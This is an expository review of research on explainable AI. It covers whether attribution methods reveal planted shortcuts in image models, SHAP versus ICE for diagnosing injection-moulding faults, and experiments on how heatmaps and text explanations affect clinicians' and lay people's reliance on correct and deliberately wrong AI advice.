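Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case by planting shortcuts in the training images. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age on the altered set. To confirm that the network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to X-rays it had placed in other age groups and counted how often its prediction switched to pre-puberty. They kept networks that switched more than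 85% of the time and compared them with normal networks, which switched less than 10% of the time. They also planted stripes and a blurred background, and repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

When the researchers gave the shortcut network a tagged hand X-ray, four attribution methods marked the tag reasonably well. The similarity between their maps and an ideal map of the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. The methods also marked the tag when the normal network, which ignored it, was given the same X-ray, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61. An engineer who sees a bright tag on a heatmap therefore can't be sure that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

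An engineer who doesn't know about the tag might look only at X-rays without one. On those X-rays, Guided BackProp's maps for the shortcut network and the normal network were very similar, with a similarity score of 0.75. The maps from the other three methods differed more, with scores of 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps would not have revealed the shortcut. This seems right, because the engineer would need a normal network for comparison, and Arun and colleagues found that retraining alone can change a map by that much.

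The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types tested. Explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the faulty model. When participants were told about possible shortcuts, only TCAV lowered the median to 2. TCAV tests whether a model responds to a concept the user has chosen, so it can reveal a shortcut only to someone who already suspects it.

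*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, concluding that some types of explanation may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a different score, which allows comparisons between all types of explanation. A good score would not show whether an engineer would notice signs of a shortcut and interpret them correctly.

An engineer who suspects that a network uses a tag in the images as a shortcut can test for this without an explanation method, by adding the tag to images that lack it. Adebayo and colleagues did this to select their networks.

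### Which setting made the part too heavy?

Factory data are often tables of settings and sensor readings. An experimenter who controls the machine can create a fault and check whether the explanation identifies it. *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality* (Muaz, Sajid and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on an injection moulding machine, which forces molten plastic into a mould.

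The researchers varied six settings: injection speed, cooling time, packing pressure, packing time, mould temperature and melt temperature. Packing is the stage in which the machine keeps the plastic under pressure after filling the mould. They ran 77 combinations of settings 20 times each and weighed the part from each of the 1,540 cycles. They then trained two models to predict the weight, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and a small neural network. Both had an average error below 0.05% of the weight, or about 1% of the difference between the lightest and heaviest parts. Parts from every combination were in both the training and the test data, which made the weights easier to predict.

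Muaz and colleagues wanted to know whether the effect of one setting depends on another, and measured this with Friedman's H-statistic. For two settings j and k,

H² = Σ (PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ)² / Σ PDⱼₖ²

Here PDⱼₖ is the model's average prediction when both settings are fixed, and PDⱼ and PDₖ are its average predictions when only setting j or only setting k is fixed. All three are measured relative to the overall average prediction. The sums run over the parts in the sample. H is 0 if the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, and 1 if the settings matter only in combination. Melt temperature and packing time interacted most with the other settings. For example, extending the packing time from 1.03 to 3.03 seconds changed the predicted weight by 0.49 grams at a melt temperature of 240°C, but by only 0.25 grams at 247°C.

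Muaz and colleagues then compared SHAP with individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which engineers had already used for injection moulding. An ICE plot shows how the predicted weight of one part changes as one setting varies over its full range and the other five stay fixed. They scored each setting by how much its ICE curve varied and, for SHAP, by the absolute value of its attribution.

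The right answer is clear when only one setting has changed. The researchers treated the middle value of every setting as ideal, so a part made at a melt temperature of 260°C, with everything else at its middle value, has the wrong weight because of the melt temperature. SHAP correctly ranked melt temperature first for such parts. It identified the altered setting in all cases except one, cooling time in the random forest. ICE ranked packing time first for every part, whichever setting the researchers had changed. The two methods differed in the same way when the random forest predicted the part's flatness instead of its weight.

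Muaz and colleagues attribute SHAP's success to the way it accounts for interactions between settings. A simpler explanation is that SHAP measures how much each setting contributed to one part's difference from a baseline, while ICE shows how the predicted weight changes as a setting varies over its range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra second of packing time adds 0.25 grams and each extra degree of melt temperature adds 0.005 grams, with no interaction. A part made 20 degrees too hot is 0.10 grams too heavy. With an average part as the baseline, SHAP assigns all 0.10 grams to melt temperature. ICE still ranks packing time first, because packing time can shift the weight by 0.50 grams over its two-second range, while melt temperature can shift it by only 0.20 grams over its 40-degree range.

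ICE therefore shows which control affects the weight most, and SHAP shows where this part differed from the average. Muaz and colleagues accept that adjusting the packing time could bring the weight back to normal, but they worry that this would leave the real cause in place and might spoil some other quality of the part. That is a good reason to prefer SHAP for finding causes in this experiment, but it doesn't make the ICE plots wrong.

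The experiment was also unusually favourable to SHAP. The researchers set each input independently, so the data contained no suppressor variables like the temperature sensor in the previous section, and the study can't show how often such variables distort explanations in a real plant. The cause was always one of the six inputs. If a worn valve had made a part too heavy, the SHAP scores would not have reflected it, because they explain only the weight the model predicts from the settings. An operator could also have spotted a single altered value by checking a list of normal settings, without any explanation. No operators took part, so nobody knows whether the ICE rankings would have led them to adjust the wrong control.

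### How often methods disagree, and how people choose

When the researchers changed one setting at a time, SHAP and ICE gave different main causes for five of the six settings with the neural network. Researchers call such conflicts the disagreement problem, which Krishna and colleagues studied among practitioners in 2022. The rate of disagreement depends on the model, the methods and how disagreement is defined. Bove and colleagues note that two explanations can differ in which inputs they rank highest, in the order of those inputs or in the direction of their effects. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, adds that heatmaps can be sensitive to how the images were prepared.

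In the cancer images, the methods partly disagreed. Costa da Silva measured the overlap between pairs of methods with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two maps share divided by the sum of their areas. Scores ranged from 0.52, for Grad-CAM and a version of LIME that divides the image into squares, to 0.71, for GradCAM++ and a version of LIME that averages several ways of dividing the image. SHAP and GradCAM++ scored 0.68. The level of agreement these scores represent depends on the size of the highlighted areas, since two maps that each covered a random half of the patch would score about 0.5.

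Costa da Silva suggests treating a region as more reliable if at least two of the three most similar methods mark it. This would filter out some quirks of individual methods, but not errors that the methods share. In the experiment with hospital tags, all four attribution methods marked the tag on X-rays even when the network ignored it, so a vote among them would have confirmed the mistake.

People often choose a method less systematically than this. Bove and colleagues cite research in which people faced with conflicting explanations lost trust in the system, rejected it or picked a method because it was popular. They also warn that a company could pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look most reasonable.

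*Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 studies from industry and medicine, found that no method was best in every case. Gradient-based methods are fast enough for near real-time inspection but locate defects only coarsely. Methods that repeatedly alter the input, such as LIME, give finer detail but need more computation and are less robust. The review recommends choosing a method based on the task, the data and the time available.

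Computing time alone may determine which explanation method a pathology laboratory can use. A slide typically contains between 10,000 and 50,000 patches. Costa da Silva calculates that GradCAM++ would need 10 to 50 minutes to explain all of them on one graphics processor, while the averaged version of LIME would need 87 to 440 hours. Costa da Silva therefore proposes GradCAM++ for routine use, with SHAP available when the network is uncertain or the heatmap conflicts with the pathologist's impression. Costa da Silva calls this scheme a hypothesis and says it is essential to study pathologists working with the maps before anyone claims that the maps are ready for clinical use.

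## Experiments with clinicians who received wrong AI advice

A heatmap centred on the wrong part of an X-ray should warn a doctor that the model's diagnosis may be wrong. In a randomised study published in JAMA in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested whether it does.

### Heatmaps that highlighted bones

In the study, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying the blood with enough oxygen. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. According to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist, the first two cases were a baseline without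 AI input, the next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague.

In three of the six AI cases, the predictions came from a model trained to be reasonably accurate. In the other three, they came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Chance decided whether a clinician saw the predictions alone (231 people) or with heatmaps (226 people). AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the share of correct diagnoses in each condition:

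| What the clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes one of these heatmaps, with the collarbones and spine highlighted in yellow and green. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. Most of the loss of accuracy with biased models came from false positives like these.

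The heatmaps correctly showed that the model had used the bones, so the failure arose in how readers used them. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so their true effect could range from making the loss slightly worse to recovering more than half of it. They also added 1.5 points when the model was sound, which suggests that they gave little help specifically with spotting a bad model.

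The researchers recorded clinicians' diagnoses but not their reasoning, so the reasons for the failure are partly guesswork. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the biased heatmaps to be obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model. To do that, clinicians had to notice the highlighted bones, know that highlighting marks what the model used, conclude that bones are not evidence of pneumonia, and disregard the model's estimate. US regulators had hoped that clinicians would reason this way. However, AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI can be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Someone who has never heard of a model using age as a shortcut could easily mistake highlighted collarbones for a technical glitch.

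*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a later experiment on acute respiratory failure, in which 125 clinicians saw inaccurate AI predictions and 134 had them withheld. Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, and significantly less often when they saw the inaccurate predictions. When the system withheld those predictions, they chose correctly 55% of the time, and the difference from 62% could be due to chance. However, clinicians with no experience of AI missed more conditions that needed treatment when predictions were withheld. They may have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance.

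### Advice on drugs and doses

In 2021 Jacobs and colleagues tested a tool that recommended antidepressants, and some of its recommendations were deliberately poor. Explanations did not protect clinicians from the poor recommendations, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023).

Nagendran and colleagues ran their own experiment with 86 intensive care doctors, who prescribed for patients with sepsis on a computer. For each patient, the doctors chose the next hour's dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients under a mixture of four conditions:

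- the patient's record alone;
- the record and the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients;
- the record and the AI's suggested doses;
- the record, the AI's suggested doses and a list of five inputs as an explanation.

The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests doses for each group. The list showed the five inputs on which the patient most resembled the typical member of the group. Doctors could therefore see why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why such patients should receive that dose.

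The AI's suggestion shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with seeing the record alone. When the suggestion came with an explanation, the shift was 85 millilitres an hour. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with or without the explanation. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted fluid doses by 70 millilitres an hour, which was not statistically significant. Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and these ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice.

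Specialists disagree on the right doses in sepsis, so this experiment measured how much the AI's suggestions influenced doctors rather than how often doctors made errors. Explanations could have made doctors follow good suggestions more and bad ones less without changing the average shift. Nagendran and colleagues offer several other possible reasons for the result. The suggestion alone may already have persuaded every doctor open to persuasion, or doctors may have decided early on whether to use the explanations. Several doctors also commented that the listed inputs made little physiological sense. This problem is hard to fix, because when a system finds patterns unknown to doctors, its explanations will often look wrong to them.

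*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* compared how physicians responded to safe and unsafe AI advice in a physical simulation of intensive care. Physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but still let some unsafe ones through. They also looked more at the unsafe recommendations, but paid no more attention than usual to the explanations. They seem to have noticed that something was odd without turning to the explanation to find out what.

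### Correct explanations of wrong diagnoses

An explanation may contain true statements even if the diagnosis is wrong. For example, a text might accurately describe a cloudy patch at the base of the right lung but wrongly attribute it to pneumonia. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied how such explanations affect the reader.

Researchers recruited 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom could read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia or fluid overload, and the suggestion was right 70% of the time. It came with no explanation for 20 X-rays, a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, a text explanation for 20 and both for 20. Three radiologists had rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its content was clinically correct, and the researchers counted those in the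 upper half of the ratings as correct.

Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated the cases with correct AI advice from those with wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, participants with text explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Text explanations that were largely correct were the most harmful, making participants 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than if they had seen no explanation.

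When the AI's advice was right but its explanation was poor, text also increased agreement, and participants were 6.6 points more accurate than with heatmaps. Text seems to have made people more likely to agree with the AI in general, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

Heatmaps could also mislead clinicians. When a good heatmap accompanied wrong advice, or a poor one accompanied right advice, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation.

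When an AI diagnosis is wrong, the safest explanation is a visibly bad one, because it helps doctors recognise the mistake. If a developer improved a model's descriptions of X-rays without improving its diagnoses, reviewers would probably welcome the change, but doctors would lose one of the signs that a diagnosis is wrong. They also can't know in advance whether an explanation is helpful or harmful.

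Participants' preferences would not have revealed the problem. When Kayser and colleagues asked them to rank what they had seen, participants put text first and heatmaps last. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, though the two were equally accurate.

*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues of radiologists who used a large language model. When the model gave step-by-step reasoning, radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses and relied on it more appropriately. When it listed alternative diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, they were more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step reasoning may work better because radiologists can check its intermediate claims against the image. Many doctors in the design workshop that Bove and colleagues describe had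 asked for alternative hypotheses, so doctors may request explanations that don't protect them from wrong advice.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 participants to judge eight kinds of explanation, including heatmaps, boxes drawn around the suspected disease, written reports, chatbot conversations and combinations of these. The paper calls the participants physicians, although 15% were medical students. For each kind of explanation, participants saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis.

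Across all formats, 50% of participants trusted the false diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. Participants rated a box combined with a report highest for clarity, completeness, speed and practical use, but 32% of diagnoses with this format were still false and another 20% were partly false. 88% of participants agreed that it was important for AI to explain its diagnosis.

The ranking of the formats is weak evidence, because each format had only one wrong diagnosis and a difficult X-ray could have produced the same result. The contents of the explanations may also have mattered more than their format. In one of the paper's illustrations, the diagnosis is atelectasis, in which part of the lung deflates, but the attached report mentions a small pneumothorax (air outside the lung) and says the lungs are otherwise clear. An attentive reader could catch that contradiction without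 looking at the X-ray, but could not catch the errors that way in the fluent, mostly correct texts that did the most harm in Kayser's experiment.

### The same mistakes without explanations

Doctors also follow wrong advice that comes with no explanation, as *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) showed in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. The 50% figure therefore doesn't show that the explanations were to blame.

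The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. These labels were wrong, because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

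In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the correct rating was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
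| Useless drug: rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians treated patients according to the labels, and the outcomes did not correct their beliefs. Their choices made the labels harder to check, because treating 89% of 30 "highly sensitive" patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to estimate reliably how many would have recovered without the drug. Only the first experiment measured the physicians' general attitude to AI and how reliable they thought this system was, and neither had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

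This setting was artificial even for a laboratory, because the label was the only information about each patient. A real doctor would also have a medical history to compare with the label. The researchers did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and Vinas and colleagues suspect that most participants assumed it was reliable.

Mammogram readers have made similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46%, depending on experience. In a study published in July 2026, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Readers also spent less time on those images,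 according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

Clinicians can therefore over-rely on AI advice even when it comes without an explanation. To measure the effect of an explanation, an experiment must include a group that gets the same advice without one. The Jabbour, Nagendran and Kayser studies all made this comparison. Heatmaps made little difference in Jabbour's study, as did the list of inputs in Nagendran's. Kayser's text explanations provide the clearest evidence that an explanation increased overreliance.

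### Experiments in which explanations helped

In other experiments, explanations reduced mistakes. In a 2026 study in European Radiology, Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. The radiologists worked first unaided, then with AI recommendations, and finally with recommendations and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The recommendations rated how suspicious each mammogram was, and the researchers had secretly moved 30% of these ratings one category up or down.

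AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the altered advice came before readers' own judgement, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When it came afterwards, they changed a correct judgement to match it in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. Heatmaps roughly halved both rates in this experiment, although Pesapane said that "a confident algorithm can also make an error more persuasive".

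Two features of the design limit how far the result generalizes. The radiologists saw heatmaps in the last round, when they had already read the same mammograms twice and knew the AI better. The researchers also seem to have altered the recommendations but not the heatmaps, so the heatmaps still reflected the model's original and usually more accurate output. A radiologist could then notice that a recommendation suggesting cancer did not match a heatmap that showed little sign of it. When the model itself makes a mistake, its heatmap and recommendation come from the same faulty calculation, as they did for Jabbour's biased models, so they may not conflict.

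The largest favourable study, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), concerned bleeding inside the skull. In it, 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees each reviewed 50 head scans in three separate sessions, one without AI, one with a plain prediction, and one with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The sessions were in random order, which avoids one of the problems with the mammography study. The Lancet Digital Health published the trial in 2026.

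In *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, Yesil (2026) reports that the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading scans unaided. A doctor who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with such advice.

This figure combines the benefits of good advice and annotations, so it doesn't show what the annotations added. It also doesn't cover cases in which the AI was wrong. Gaube and colleagues report that annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed, but they don't report that annotations helped anyone reject bad advice.

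In other studies, most of the benefit has come from the prediction itself. In the foetal-age study by Nicolson and colleagues, the model's predictions cut the average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, while the effect of adding explanations varied from person to person. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, and only to 88.5% when heatmaps were added. Of the decisions they changed because of the heatmaps, 31% changed for the worse.

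The annotations on the head scans may have worked because doctors could check them. Each mark shows a doctor where to look for blood, and the doctor can then see whether it is there. The highlighted path in Fok and Weld's maze is similarly easy to verify. Jabbour's heatmaps required clinicians to work out what a pattern of bright bones implied about the model, which is much harder. If this is right, explanations should help most when they point to evidence that the user can recognise but might have missed. They would help less when the AI overlooks a bleed, because it would have nothing to mark.

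A study's conclusion also depends on which kind of mistake it emphasises. Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting right advice did more harm than following wrong advice, partly because right suggestions outnumber wrong ones. If 80 of 100 suggestions are right, a doctor who rejects 15% of the right ones makes 12 mistakes, while a doctor who accepts half of the 20 wrong ones makes 10. *Calibrating Reliance* likewise found that ignoring AI was the more common and more serious problem among over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. The participants gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, which probably made them more inclined to stick to their own.

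Clinicians' expertise also matters: explained X-ray advice has helped non-specialists more than radiologists. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study in which clinicians received both right and wrong recommendations. Explanations improved performance overall, but they could still have failed when the advice was wrong.

### How far the results apply in hospitals

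These experiments contained far more errors than a hospital would accept. In Jabbour's study, half of the AI cases came from biased models, and in Wagner and Schlippe's, half of the diagnoses were false. The advice was wrong 30% of the time in the studies by Kayser and Pesapane and 20% of the time in the one on brain scans. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but with so many, the results can't show whether a tool does more good than harm.

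In Jabbour's study, clinicians shown heatmaps gained 4.4 points of accuracy from the standard model and lost 9.1 from the biased one. By a rough calculation, the advice would improve their average accuracy as long as it was biased in less than about a third of cases. Without heatmaps, the limit would be about a fifth. But biased advice affects some patients more than others. A model that treats age as a sign of pneumonia could improve diagnosis across a hospital while misleading doctors about most patients over 80.

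It isn't clear whether frequent errors make doctors look more or less gullible. People who see a mistake every few cases may become suspicious, while a system that is right for weeks could make them less careful. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to build confidence, and their readers were very easily misled afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that their figures can't be applied directly to practice, since they show how people respond to what they believe is an AI, not how they use a working product.

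Written cases also leave out ways doctors could discover that a diagnosis is wrong. Jabbour's participants answered a web survey and could not examine the patient, order another test or wait a few hours to see whether treatment worked. But in an editorial published with the study, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues argued that lack of time in hospitals would probably make errors from deferring to AI worse, AuntMinnie reports. In the intensive care simulation, a colleague's intervention also persuaded a minority of physicians to follow unsafe advice.

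None of these experiments put patients at risk, so doctors may have taken less care than they would in practice. Kayser and colleagues doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth of participants to encourage effort, but a bonus is a weak substitute for being responsible for a patient.

The experiments were also short. Nagendran's took about 45 minutes, which gave doctors little time to learn when to trust the system. Months of use might teach them its weaknesses, but the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues still believed the labels even though they saw the outcome of each of their 60 decisions immediately. Hospital doctors often learn the outcome much later, or never.

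## Experiments comparing specialists, generalists and patients

Nearly all the participants in the experiments above were clinicians, but patients now read AI explanations too. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, in which one in three people used AI for health advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how patients who use AI may arrive convinced of a wrong diagnosis, so the doctor has to talk them out of it as well as find the right one.

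*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how lay people and doctors respond to the same kinds of explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and the main figures in DHInsights' account of that version match those in the 2025 preprint.

### Two tasks and four kinds of help

The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (a harmless mole). A tutorial first taught them the usual warning signs, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. An AI model gave its own diagnosis of each image. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on ten and wrong on two for every participant, which is close to its real accuracy.

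The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed up to three possible diagnoses into a text box that suggested names from a list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the images showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right on an average of about 9.5 of the 12 images. A group of 320 medical students did the same task.

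Chance decided which of four kinds of help each participant got:

- the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, with no explanation;
- the diagnosis with a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- the diagnosis with three similar pictures that had the same label;
- the diagnosis with a text explanation.

The experiment also randomized when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. Some made their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's and could revise their answer. Others saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, and reconsidered their answer once that diagnosis had disappeared from the screen.

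The text came from GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can process images, and not from the model that made the diagnosis. The researchers sent GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis and told it to explain the diagnosis in a few short bullet points. GPT-4V had no access to the first model's calculations, so its text could be plausible but would match that model's reasoning only by luck. It also had no chance to disagree, because the researchers asked it for visible features that supported the diagnosis even if the diagnosis was wrong.

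### Text persuades lay people whether or not it is right

AI advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all the improvement came from harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by 11 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The advice therefore mainly helped people avoid mistaking harmless moles for cancer, perhaps because the tutorial had already made them quick to suspect it.

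The kinds of help had quite different effects on accuracy, shown in the table as changes in percentage points. For physicians, the fourth column is based only on their first diagnosis. In the last column, a case is correct if any of their three diagnoses was right.

| | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all images | Physicians, first diagnosis | Physicians, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
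| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

For lay people, text was the most helpful type of explanation when the AI was right and the most harmful when it was wrong. Compared with the diagnosis alone, it added 4.8 points in the first case and subtracted 6.5 in the second. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself. Together they widen the gap between results with right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6), which is narrowly significant.

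Participants also seem to have paid little attention to the quality of the text explanations. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text improved accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than similar pictures or heatmaps did. When the AI was wrong but the explanation was good, text lowered accuracy by 12 points more than heatmaps did. Kayser and colleagues had found similar results among doctors reading X-rays.

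The texts rarely mentioned warning signs that were absent, and more often cited one that was only partly present or hard to see. In one case the model mistook an abnormal but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the text included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Someone who learned the warning signs ten minutes earlier can see that the mole is slightly lopsided and feel that they have checked the AI's reasoning, whereas a dermatologist would know that harmless moles can be lopsided too.

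Xu and colleagues suggest that text is so persuasive because it saves the reader work. Readers have to interpret a heatmap or compare similar pictures, but a text gives them a finished explanation. Naming an "irregular border" may also lead the reader to see one. The experiment tested neither idea, but it did show that when the AI was wrong, text weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy, so they were less likely to sense that an answer was doubtful.

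### How accurate must the AI be?

The figures for lay people make it possible to estimate when text explanations do more good than harm. If the AI is right on a share *a* of images, the expected changes in accuracy, in points, are

Text: 13.4*a* − 21.1(1 − *a*)

Diagnosis only: 8.6*a* − 14.6(1 − *a*)

With ten correct and two wrong diagnoses, the AI's accuracy, *a*, is 10/12. At that accuracy, text adds about 7.7 points and the diagnosis alone about 4.7, which matches the researchers' measurements. Text loses its advantage if accuracy falls to about 58%, where 4.8*a* equals 6.5(1 − *a*).

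By then, however, both kinds of help already lower people's accuracy. Text does so when the AI is right less than 61% of the time, and the diagnosis alone does so below 63%. If all mistakes matter equally, text was therefore the better choice for lay people whenever the AI was accurate enough to be worth consulting.

But some mistakes about melanoma are worse than others. Suppose 100 people each judge 12 images. Compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, adding a text explanation gives them 48 more right answers where the AI is right and 13 fewer where it is wrong. The text helps overall unless each of the 13 lost answers matters nearly four times as much as each of the 48 gained. If most of the 13 were missed cancers and most of the 48 only avoided unnecessary appointments, the lost answers could well matter that much. The published averages don't show how many of the answers were of these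 kinds.

The calculation also assumes that each piece of advice would have the same effect if the AI made more mistakes, but people who noticed frequent errors might become warier. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people did much better than the AI on images with atypical symptoms or unrelated features. A less accurate model would also fail on ordinary images, and it's unclear whether people would be better or worse at catching those errors. Because the differences between text and the diagnosis alone are themselves uncertain, 58% is a rough guide to the size of the trade-off and not a threshold that a regulator could use.

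### Why physicians did best with the diagnosis alone

Without help, physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in 16.1%. All four kinds of help greatly improved these results. For the first diagnosis, the AI's answer without an explanation helped most and text helped least, while the order was reversed among lay people.

Zewe reports this as a finding that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy was 8.1 points lower with text explanations than with the diagnosis alone, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher. When a correct answer among any of the three diagnoses counted, accuracy was highest with heatmaps. The experiment does show that none of the explanations clearly made physicians more accurate than the diagnosis alone did.

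Xu and colleagues believe that physicians check a text against what they already know and treat it with caution. They may be right, but caution is harmful when the advice is good. When the AI was right, physicians with text gained about 10 points less than those with the diagnosis alone, though this difference, too, could be chance. When it was wrong, the kind of help made almost no difference. A physician who can't identify a rash may mainly need the name of a disease, which is often enough to recall what it looks like. Bullet points from GPT-4V about colour and borders might only give the physician something to disagree with. If so, the text caused some underreliance without protecting anyone from the AI's errors, although the study is too small to confirm this.

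Text explanations had one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence was a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text explanations and 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, the correlation was also higher with text than with the other kinds of help. This could be valuable even without a gain in accuracy, because a doctor who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can refer those patients to a dermatologist.

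### Were the physicians resistant, or did they have nothing to lose?

The study's best-known conclusion is that expertise protects people from bad advice, and Columbia DBMI calls expertise a firewall. Wrong diagnoses lowered lay people's accuracy by 15 to 21 points, while physicians' accuracy changed by an average of zero to about two points.

Lay people, however, were right about 70% of the time on their own, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by as much as 70 points. Physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so theirs could fall by no more than about 11.5 points. The measure also misses cases where a physician swaps one wrong diagnosis for another suggested by the AI, because accuracy is zero before and after. The physician has still followed bad advice, and a real patient might get the wrong treatment.

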